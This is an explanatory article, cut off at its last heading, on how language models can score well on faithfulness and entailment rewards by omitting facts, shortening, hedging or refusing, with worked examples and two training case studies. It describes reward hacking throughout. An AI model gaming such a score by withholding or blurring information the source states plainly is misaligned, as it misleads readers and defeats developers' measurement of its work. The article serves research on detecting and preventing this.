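# Omission, brevity and hedging as ways to score well on faithfulness rewards

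## What a faithfulness score checks and what it leaves out

In research on computer-written text, faithfulness means that a source supports everything the text asserts. The source may be a news article that a language model summarizes, or a few web pages that a search tool gives the model along with a user's question. Factuality, a related property, means that what the text asserts is true of the world. Checkers usually test it against evidence they retrieve from an encyclopedia or the web. Language models often make both kinds of error, inventing dates, names and causes in otherwise fluent prose, so researchers have built automatic scorers to count these errors. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them.

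Faithfulness scorers check only the claims a text makes. They do not penalize omitted facts, so a model can raise its score by saying less, being vaguer, or declining to answer.

### Two ways of checking

The simpler procedure judges the whole text at once. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true, and a natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that estimates whether this relation holds between two texts. To score a summary, the program gives the classifier the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and takes the probability it assigns to "entailed". Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summarizer at Google on this signal in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They used the logarithm of that probability as the score and counted a probability above 0.5 as a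 pass. One wrong date should make an otherwise accurate summary fail, and the result doesn't show where the error is.

*PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a finer version, now common practice, that compares each sentence of the summary with the entire source and reports the share of sentences that pass.

Sentences are still coarse units, though. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that a sentence from ChatGPT held 4.4 separate pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Their procedure therefore splits the text into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every claim on its own. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, had annotators break each biography into claims, and had other annotators look each claim up in Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

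$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported}\,]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of claims in the text $y$. Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, with a language model to do the splitting and a retrieval system to find the evidence, whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call the general pattern "Decompose-Then-Verify", and most current scorers for long answers follow it.

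A second language model can also act as the judge, following written instructions that have to cover sentences with nothing to check. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge to label a connective such as "In summary" as faithful, with low confidence. This is sensible for evaluation, since there is no reason to count a connective as false, but it also means that a sentence with no content can count as a success.

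### Precision, coverage and F1

Suppose a text makes $k$ claims, the source supports $s$ of them, and $n$ facts in the source matter to the reader. If each supported claim states a different one of those facts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{k}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{s}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}} = \frac{2s}{k+n}.$$

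Precision is the share of the text's claims that are correct. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the important facts that the text conveys. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is low when either is low.

The formula for precision does not include $n$, the number of relevant facts. A text whose only claim is correct scores 1.0 whether there are five relevant facts or fifty. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) makes this point using a benchmark with a complete list of the relevant facts. Min and colleagues had already acknowledged the limitation when they introduced their metric. They wrote that a model that "generates text with fewer facts" may score higher, and left coverage to later work.

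A second gap in their definition is that it averages only over the prompts the model answers. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest; counting each refusal as a zero would lower that to about 50%. Cutting off the last third of every biography would also have raised the average without adding to the model's knowledge, because in all three systems that Min and colleagues examined, claims near the end were supported much less often than claims near the start. That is probably because models begin with well-known facts such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

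Coverage goes unmeasured mostly because it takes more work to measure than precision, which can be checked with only the text and the source. To measure coverage, somebody has to decide which facts matter, and nobody has the full list for an open question. Some evaluations have a partial list. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of small research agents that cite their sources, uses a known set of correct sources for each question and multiplies faithfulness by the share of those sources that the agent cites. Otherwise, an agent could score well by accurately reporting the wrong sources.

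### Why a weaker claim is a safer claim

Vagueness is safe for a reason that has nothing to do with the quality of the scorer. Entailment is transitive: if a source entails a claim, and the claim entails a weaker claim, then the source entails the weaker claim too. Jiang and colleagues give a chain of this kind:

- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
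- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Michael Collins was a pilot.

Any source that supports the first line also supports the other three, but the reverse is not true. A source that puts the mission in another year would contradict the first line but not the others. So a model that is unsure of its facts can always move down the list to a weaker claim, which will either raise its chance of passing a perfect check or leave it unchanged.

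Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn this into a formal method. They count an output $y$ as correct when the reference $y^*$ entails it, and they define $E(y)$ as the set of all statements that entail $y$. For the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, the reference is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. The set for "Kentucky" includes every place in the state, so it is much larger than the set for an exact farm and much more likely to contain the truth. Their algorithm weakens an answer step by step, in practice by deleting the least certain claims, until the chance of error falls below a limit the user picks. It can always meet the limit because it can weaken any answer to the empty output, which every reference entails.

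Deleting a statement also weakens a text, since "The bridge closed on Monday and two people were hurt" entails "The bridge closed on Monday". Under a perfect whole-text entailment check, no deletion can lower the score. Claim-by-claim precision is slightly stricter, because deleting a claim raises the expected average only if that claim was less certain than the average of the others.

An NLI model is a statistical classifier and can misjudge a weakened sentence, so the argument shows the direction of the pressure but not its exact size. A summary can also mislead readers even when the source entails it. If a report states that all forty passengers died, a summary saying only that some passengers died would pass, because the report entails it.

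### A worked example

Suppose a source contains five facts that matter to the reader. A model can write one claim for each of four of them, and the probabilities that the source supports these claims as worded are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. It can't write a claim for the fifth. Its answer starts with the claim most likely to be supported and can add the others in descending order of probability. The third column below assumes that whether one claim is supported is independent of the others.

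| Claims stated | Average precision | Chance that everything is right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

A claim-by-claim scorer reports average precision, while a strict check of the whole text corresponds to the chance that everything is right. Although the model's knowledge is the same in every row, both measures are highest when it states only one claim. F1, computed as twice the expected number of supported claims divided by the sum of the number of claims made and five, is highest when the model states all four.

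Adding a claim affects each measure differently. Average precision falls whenever the next claim is less certain than the mean so far. The chance of a flawless text falls with any claim that is less than completely certain, and the fourth claim, at 0.60, lowers it from 0.75 to 0.45. F1 rises as long as the next claim's chance exceeds half the current F1. For the fourth claim that threshold is 0.34, well below 0.60, so F1 rises.

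That low bar is also a weakness. Once F1 has reached 0.74, adding a fifth claim with a 40% chance of being right would raise it further, so F1 can reward claims that are more likely wrong than right. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's file might prefer the two-claim version to one that more likely than not contains an error. F1 penalizes omission, but the penalty is not necessarily the right size for a given reader.

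### Training on the score

The gap matters most when a score becomes a training target. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces texts. A scorer gives each text a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward texts more likely. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the common objective of these methods as $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, the average reward over the texts that a policy with parameters $\theta$ generates. The reward affects the update only through each text's advantage, which is how much better the text scored than the policy's average from the same starting point. A nearly empty summary is therefore reinforced as strongly as an accurate summary of the same document with the same score.

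Reward hacking is the name for what follows when the reward and the real goal come apart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates it compactly. Let $J$ be the average of the reward in use and $J^*$ the average of the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

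$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

The example above meets the definition if precision is the reward in use and F1 is the true reward. Switching from a policy that states all four claims to one that states a single claim raises precision from 0.84 to 0.99 but lowers F1 from 0.74 to 0.33. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that simply leaves out some of the goals is usually unsafe. Over the set of all randomized policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result concerns which policies exist and does not predict that training will find the bad ones.

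*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models training as the division of limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures, and proves that an optimized system puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones. Coverage is one such quality under a precision reward, which discourages it more strongly than the model assumes. Extra coverage can lower the score, rather than merely going unrewarded as in the model, because each additional claim is another chance to fail.

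*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive length among the typical results of training chatbots on human preferences, since raters tend to favour longer answers. The paper traces this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law doesn't predict whether outputs will get longer or shorter, and a reward for faithfulness makes them shorter.

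The usual brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training starts from a model that already writes acceptable text, the anchor model, and the penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from the anchor's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

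Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the score, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the anchor model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. In practice the program computes the penalty for each token (a word or part of one) as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible policy under the penalty is the anchor model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the anchor writes the four-claim summary a hundred times as often as the one-claim summary, and the reward is average precision, so that the short one scores 0.15 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the short summary becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to the full one, which remains some 22 times as likely overall. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor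 is about 1,800, and the short summary becomes about 18 times as likely as the full one. The penalty contains no term for coverage either. It keeps the policy close to the anchor, so coverage survives to the extent that the anchor's summaries were already informative.

A strong penalty for drifting from the anchor can reduce accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking under automatic checkers, reports a setting in which raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty kept the model close to the anchor's mixture of good and bad outputs among those the checker accepts. Other recent work on reasoning drops the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to zero, arguing that a rule-based check of a mathematical answer stays accurate however far the policy drifts. *Learning When to Think* (2026)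 does the same because the anchor would limit new behaviours such as answering quickly or stopping early. Neither reason transfers well to faithfulness, because an NLI model is a learned classifier that can misjudge unfamiliar text, and a designer would want the anchor to limit early stopping.

Many of the recent experiments use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an output ought to be. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and sets the advantage of output $i$ to

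$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

so that outputs above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. Take the four rows of the table as a group, with their expected precision as rewards. The advantages come out at about +1.0, +0.7, −0.2 and −1.5, in order of increasing length. With F1 as the reward they are −1.6, −0.1, +0.7 and +1.0. Division by the standard deviation means that a modest spread in precision, 0.84 to 0.99, produces a push as strong as the far wider spread in F1. Liu and colleagues found a further tilt in GRPO's original formula, which divides each output's contribution by its length: among outputs with a positive advantage, the shorter ones get the larger updates. Among outputs with a negative advantage the tilt runs the other way, because the longer ones get the milder penalty. In training on mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues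 found that the bias lengthened responses, especially wrong ones, and they proposed a corrected version without the division.

### Four ways of saying less

Omission, brevity, hedging and abstention all help on a precision score, and all of them have respectable uses.

Omission means leaving out a fact that a good summary or answer would contain. Every summary leaves out most of its source, and it is sensible to drop a detail that the model is likely to get wrong. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to do this on request, discarding the least certain details and keeping everything else. Dropping details becomes an exploit when the model avoids small risks of error by leaving out facts that the reader needs and the source states plainly.

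A text can be cut by a third without losing any facts, and readers usually welcome the cut. Brevity becomes an exploit when the shorter text scores better because it leaves out information. A word count doesn't distinguish these cases, so evidence that outputs got shorter during training needs to be paired with a measure of how much information they contain.

Hedging weakens a claim with words such as "may" or "some", and using a broader term has the same effect. In an example from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a system that is unsure of the breed answers "Dog" instead of "Golden Retriever". That answer is honest and more useful than silence. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) observes that a one-claim answer has no spare claims to drop, so the only way to make it safer, short of refusing, is to make it less specific. Hedging becomes an exploit when it no longer reflects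 doubt. If the source says plainly that a factory closed in March, a summary that says "the factory may have faced difficulties" is hedging to suit the scorer, and it tells the reader hardly anything about the factory.

A model is right to abstain, or decline to answer, when the source does not contain the answer. If the source does contain it, abstaining exploits a scoring rule that either counts a refusal as faithful or leaves refusals out of the average.

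Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* how much it matters whether an answer omits a claim or states it more vaguely. They split GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts that call for long factual replies into 11,705 claims, and applied several editing rules to the same drafts. Their utility score gives a supported claim 1 point at full detail and 0.6 in a vaguer form, gives an omitted claim nothing, and subtracts 1 for an unsupported claim. They chose the 0.6 themselves, and another value would shift the totals somewhat.

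| Rule | Precision | Detail kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Refuse the whole answer when in doubt | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Keep, weaken or delete, with fixed cautious thresholds | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Keep, weaken or delete, with thresholds tuned on held-out data | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |

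The cautious thresholds gave the highest precision, but their utility was barely above that of the untouched draft. Refusing whole answers greatly improved precision but had the lowest utility of any rule, because it removed nearly 3,600 supported claims along with about 770 unsupported ones. Claim-by-claim deletion removed about as many unsupported claims but only roughly 110 supported ones, and its precision differed from refusal's by half a percentage point.

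## An early entailment reward corrected for length and paired with saliency (2018)

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) reports an early experiment at UNC Chapel Hill that trained a news summarizer with an entailment reward from an NLI model. The researchers expected very short sentences to get "misleadingly high entailment scores", so they multiplied the reward by the summary's relative length. They also alternated it with a reward for including important words.

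*Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) had given entailment a smaller role. It used an entailment classifier to apply a penalty to a phrase-matching score, so a caption still had to share phrases with human captions to score well. The 2018 paper made entailment a separate reward. This removed the need to tune the penalty, but a short, safe sentence could now score well on entailment even if it shared few phrases with the human-written reference.

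### The entailment reward

The summarizer was a pointer-generator, a small recurrent network from *Get To The Point* (2017) that can pick each word from its vocabulary or copy it from the article. Pasunuru and Bansal trained it on CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 287,000 training articles with human-written highlights as reference summaries. The articles average 781 tokens and the references 56.

The reward starts from the probability that the reference summary entails each sentence of the generated summary, averaged over those sentences. Using the reference as the premise is unusual, since faithfulness concerns the source. Pasunuru and Bansal got worse results when they used the full article as the premise, most likely because NLI models learn from much shorter premises. They justified using the reference by assuming that the article entails it, and therefore entails whatever the reference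 entails. But the reference doesn't entail everything the article does, so an accurate sentence about something the reference leaves out gets a low score. The reward therefore mixes faithfulness with agreement about what belongs in the summary.

Short sentences assert less, and they also benefit from a bias in the data used to train NLI models. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets that Pasunuru and Bansal used to train their classifier. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often made an entailed one by deleting words from the premise or replacing them with vaguer ones, such as "animal" for "dog", or "some" or "at least" for an exact number. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis (one that might or might not be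 true) had nine.

A simple text classifier that never saw the premise could therefore correctly label 67% of SNLI examples, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues also tested the decomposable attention model, the NLI design that Pasunuru and Bansal used. Its accuracy was 92.4% on the SNLI examples that the classifier got right and 69.4% on the rest. A model trained this way has probably learned to give short, generic sentences some credit whatever the premise contains. Length was a weaker clue in MultiNLI, which covers more genres.

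### Multiplying by length

The correction multiplies average entailment by the ratio of the two lengths:

$$\text{Entail}(y) = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(s_j \mid y^*)\right) \times \frac{|y|}{|y^*|}$$

Here $y$ is the generated summary, $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are its sentences, $y^*$ is the reference, $p(s_j \mid y^*)$ is the estimated probability that the reference entails sentence $s_j$, and the bars count tokens. Suppose the reference has 60 tokens and the model can write any of three summaries:

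| Length of summary | Average entailment | Length ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 60 tokens | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 90 tokens | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The 20-token summary would score highest on average entailment alone. The correction reverses the order, so the 90-token summary scores highest although it is the least well supported. The printed formula doesn't cap the ratio, so it also rewards excess length. Capping the ratio at 1 would cut the 90-token summary's reward to 0.60 and put the 60-token summary first. In practice the summarizer could write at most 100 tokens, which limits the ratio to about 1.8 for a reference of average length.

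The formula approximates a measure of coverage. If all sentences are about equally long, the length ratio is roughly $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of sentences in the summary and $n$ is the number in the reference. Average entailment estimates $s/k$, where $s$ is the number of summary sentences that the reference supports. Their product is $s/n$, the formula for coverage.

However, coverage counts only supported statements of different facts, and this reward doesn't check that the sentences differ. Writing one well-supported sentence three times would triple the reward. The formula also deducts nothing for a bad sentence, so under the same assumption of equal lengths, even a sentence with a 10% chance of entailment adds a little. The correction removes the incentive to stop early, but it also makes it rewarding to keep writing.

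### Weighting the important words

The other counterweight builds on ROUGE, for years the standard automatic score for summaries. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In an example from Lin (2004), the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L is higher for the first candidate, which has three words in the same order as the reference, while the second has two.

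ROUGE treats every word as equally important. Pasunuru and Bansal's variant, ROUGESal, weights each word by its saliency, an estimate of how much the word matters. To get the weights, they trained a predictor on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people marked the answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They treated the answers, which average 3.2 words, as examples of salient information. The weighted form of recall is

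$$R = \frac{\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{matched words}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \,\in\, y^*} \eta(w)},$$

where $\eta(w)$ is the predicted saliency of word $w$. Precision has the same numerator but sums over the generated summary's words in the denominator, and the final score combines the two.

For the reference "The bridge in Genoa closed on Monday" and the summary "The bridge closed", unweighted recall is 3/7, or 0.43. If the predictor gives "Genoa" and "Monday" weights of 0.5 each, "bridge" 0.2 and the other four words 0.05 each, weighted recall is 0.30/1.40, or 0.21. The weighting increases the penalty for omitting names and dates, which a model trained on entailment alone would benefit from dropping.

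The predictor was crude, identifying answer spans in SQuAD's development set with 16.87% accuracy. That figure probably understates how useful its weights were, because a sentence usually contains several phrases that someone could have written a question about.

### Alternating rewards and staying near human text

Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the two rewards, using ROUGESal for one small batch of training examples and the entailment reward for the next. This avoided having to choose weights for the usual weighted sum. For each article, the model sampled one summary and produced another by taking the most probable word at every step. The difference between the two summaries' rewards served as the advantage.

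Over many batches, alternating between the rewards has about the same effect as training on their equally weighted sum, so a reward whose values vary more still has more influence. *DORB* (2020) replaces the fixed rotation with a bandit algorithm that uses validation results to learn which reward to train on next.

Every reinforcement run also included the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to predict the next word of the human-written reference:

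$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{XE}}$$

The cross-entropy term was meant to keep the summaries readable. It also ties the model to its training data, which consists of summaries of normal length, much as a KL penalty ties a policy to its anchor model. Its weight was tiny, since $\gamma$ was 0.9999 for the entailment reward and 0.9995 for the combination with ROUGESal. But the two losses are on different scales, so these numbers don't show how strongly each one affected training.

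The limited training may have been a bigger restraint. Reinforcement learning used only 5,000 examples, under 2% of the data, with a very low learning rate, so the model had little opportunity to learn any exploit.

### Results on news summaries

Pasunuru and Bansal compared each reward with a baseline trained only with cross-entropy loss. METEOR, in the last column, is another word-matching score. It recognizes synonyms and weights recall more heavily than precision.

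| Training on CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE reward | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE and entailment | 40.37 | 17.89 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and entailment | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

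The entailment reward alone barely changed ROUGE-1 but gave the highest METEOR score. Longer summaries would produce this pattern, since METEOR gives more weight to recall, while these ROUGE scores balance recall and precision. Pasunuru and Bansal don't report output lengths, so this explanation is a guess. Nothing in the scores suggests that the summaries shrank to a few safe words.

Combining the rewards helped more on unfamiliar data. On DUC-2002, 567 news documents that the models had not trained on, ROUGE-1 was 35.50 for the baseline, 35.97 with the plain ROUGE reward, and 38.95 with ROUGESal and entailment combined.

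As intended, ROUGESal also raised the share of the reference's salient words that appeared in the generated summary, from 28.00% for the baseline to 30.86%. Some gain was to be expected, because this measure relies on the same predictor that supplied the reward. In a more independent check, the share of answers to the CNN/Daily Mail data's fill-in-the-blank questions that appeared in the summary rose from 59.36% to 64.66%.

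The gain in entailment was smaller. The average score rose from 27.21% for the baseline to 28.98% with the entailment reward, but the ROUGE reward, which doesn't involve entailment, reached 28.23%. The entailment score is also far from a measure of faithfulness. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers check 100 summaries from the original pointer-generator against the articles, and found errors in only 8%. Most of the entailment penalty must therefore have come from accurate material that the reference left out, or from misjudgments by the classifier.

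Pasunuru and Bansal showed crowd workers 100 pairs of summaries, each with one from the model trained on ROUGESal and entailment and one from the original pointer-generator. The workers preferred the new model for relevance in 55 cases and the old one in 34, with 11 ties. They also preferred the new model for readability, 54 to 33. The relevance instructions covered important content, correctness and redundancy together, so a summary could win by including more without being more faithful. Falke and colleagues similarly complained that the 2018 experiments never tested whether summaries became more correct.

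They also had reason to doubt the classifier. They took 107 articles for which another summarizer had produced both correct and incorrect candidates, and ranked the candidates with five NLI models. The decomposable attention model ranked an incorrect summary first 51.4% of the time, which was worse than a random order (50.7%) and the summarizer's own order (42.1%). Their copy of the model was trained only on SNLI and used article sentences as premises, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to Pasunuru and Bansal's reward.

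Later expert ratings were more favorable to Pasunuru and Bansal's system. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. The system scored 4.82 for consistency with the article, against 4.65 for the pointer-generator, and 3.83 against 3.55 for relevance. Its summaries were slightly longer, at 66.6 tokens against 63.5. *SummEval* doesn't specify which combination of rewards produced the summaries, and a related system with no entailment training scored 4.95 for consistency, so the entailment reward may not have caused these gains.

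The paper doesn't show how well the length correction worked, because neither the main results nor the appendix includes a run without it. Pasunuru and Bansal give the exploit as their reason for the correction, but they don't measure how far summaries would have shrunk without it, or whether the cross-entropy loss and the short training would have prevented the shrinkage anyway.

### The cost of relying on references

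Both counterweights need a human-written summary for every training example. News sites supply highlights in bulk, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no reference answer. The reference also has to be good, because this reward measures both truth and length against it.

CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries often include material that their articles don't support. In the ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected, the references scored 4.47 for consistency, below the pointer-generator's 4.65. Many contained links and teasers for other stories, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, which the experts marked down as unsupported. XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, also has problems with reference quality. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) used an entailment classifier and found that the references were less well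 entailed by their articles than one model's summaries were.

An unfaithful reference breaks the transitivity argument, because a sentence can follow from the reference without following from the article. A model that reproduces an invented detail is then fully rewarded for it, while one that states the correct fact may be penalized for contradicting the reference. Unsupported text in the reference also inflates the length target. If 15 of a reference's 60 tokens are a teaser for another story, a summary that conveys everything else in 45 tokens loses a quarter of its reward, which the model can recover by adding 15 tokens of almost any text.

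## Google's summarizer trained on entailment and held by a KL penalty (2023)

Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward needed a human-written summary for every article and included a length correction to stop the model from writing too little. In 2023 Roit and colleagues used neither when they trained a summarizer at Google to write text that the article itself entails. They relied on a KL penalty to keep the summaries informative. With a light penalty, the share of summaries that passed the entailment check rose from 64% to 95%, and the average summary became 18% shorter. Human raters rated these shorter summaries higher than the originals, including on whether they captured the article's main idea.

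### Rewarding entailment by the article

Roit and colleagues started with T5, a family of Google language models, and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce reference summaries. The result was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the anchor model. The largest version had 11 billion parameters, as did the NLI classifier that supplied the reward. The policy receives the reward only when it finishes the summary:

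$$r^{\text{NLI}}_n = \begin{cases} \log p(x, y) & \text{if token } n \text{ is the last} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y$ is the summary, and $p(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, while 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.6. Summaries with a very low probability are therefore heavily penalized, but raising the probability beyond 0.95 barely increases the reward.

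A single reward at the end doesn't show which word caused a failure. A critic, which learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary, helps the algorithm identify which words were responsible.

The KL penalty compares the policy with the anchor at every token:

$$r_n = (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{NLI}}_n + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}$$

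The logarithm is negative when the policy gives a token a higher probability than the anchor does. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between entailment and the anchor, from entailment alone at 0 to the anchor alone at 1. In practice, Roit and colleagues summed the penalties over the whole summary and applied them as a single penalty, which made training more stable.

Dividing the formula by $1-\alpha$ gives the standard form of the penalty, with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Because this reward is a logarithm, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the best possible policy simplifies to a power of the entailment probability:

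$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\; p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the anchor generates a detailed sentence 50 times as often as a trimmed version, and the classifier gives the detailed one a probability of 0.5 and the trimmed one 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the trimmed version's likelihood relative to the detailed one rises by a factor of about 320, making it six times as likely. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the factor is only 13, and the detailed version remains almost four times as likely.

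The pressure to omit a detail is much weaker when the article clearly supports it. If the probability is 0.95 with the detail and 0.99 without it, the trimmed version gains a factor of only 1.4, even under the lighter penalty. In theory, this reward mostly removes details that the classifier scores as poorly supported. But real training only approximates the best policy, and the classifier may give low scores to details that the article supports.

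### Results with a light and a heavier penalty

The main experiments used XSum, a collection of more than 200,000 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Roit and colleagues reported two settings, one with a light penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a sampling temperature of 1, and one with a heavier penalty ($\alpha = 0.2$) and a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At lower temperatures, it favors its most likely words, so the text varies less. Because the settings differ in both penalty and temperature, the penalty alone doesn't explain the gap between their results.

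The table also includes two simpler uses of the same classifier. One is to discard the 40% of training examples whose reference summary fails the entailment check. The other is to label each training example as faithful or unfaithful, then ask for a faithful summary at test time.

| 11-billion-parameter T5 on XSum | Entailed | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Summary words found in article | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
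| Ordinary supervised training | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Filtered training data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Faithfulness labels | 71.6% | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8% | 20.9 |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, light penalty | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0% | 17.7 |

The entailment column comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so it could overstate the improvement. Scores also rose on Q², a separate check that generates questions about the summary and compares the summary's answers with the article's. This suggests that the improvement wasn't due only to quirks of one classifier. But Q² also tests only what a summary asserts, so it can't detect omissions.

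By these measures the heavier penalty seems to be a good trade-off. It achieved 63% of the light penalty's gain in entailment with 39% of the shortening, and ROUGE-1 fell by half a point instead of three and a half. Part of the difference in length may come from how the models generated text, since the supervised models used beam search, which compares several candidate sentences, and the reinforced models used sampling.

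Roit and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 at temperatures of 0.3 and 1, which helps separate the two effects. A smaller $\alpha$ led to higher entailment, lower ROUGE and shorter summaries. At a given $\alpha$, the higher temperature also raised entailment and lowered ROUGE, and it moved summary lengths further from the average in the data. They suggest that more varied sampling lets the policy explore further from the reference summaries. Across all runs, entailment ranged from roughly 72% to 94%, and average length from roughly 18 to 22 tokens. They attribute the shortening to the policy learning to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies.

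Another possible shortcut was to copy sentences from the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* had warned in 2020 that an entailment score "can easily be gamed" this way, because a document entails its own first sentence. The policy didn't do this on XSum. The share of its words that also appear in the article rose, but a measure of the typical length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

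The effect on length was much smaller on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. Even with the light penalty, the average summary shrank from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens, and ROUGE-1 fell from 36.8 to 36.6. The supervised model's summaries already passed the entailment check 94.1% of the time, so dropping details could add little reward. Training raised the pass rate to 99.4%.

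For comparison, an existing summarizer trained on human preferences averaged 37.1 tokens per TL;DR summary, and 94.6% of its summaries passed the check. That training had made its summaries longer than the supervised model's but not noticeably better supported.

### Which details disappeared

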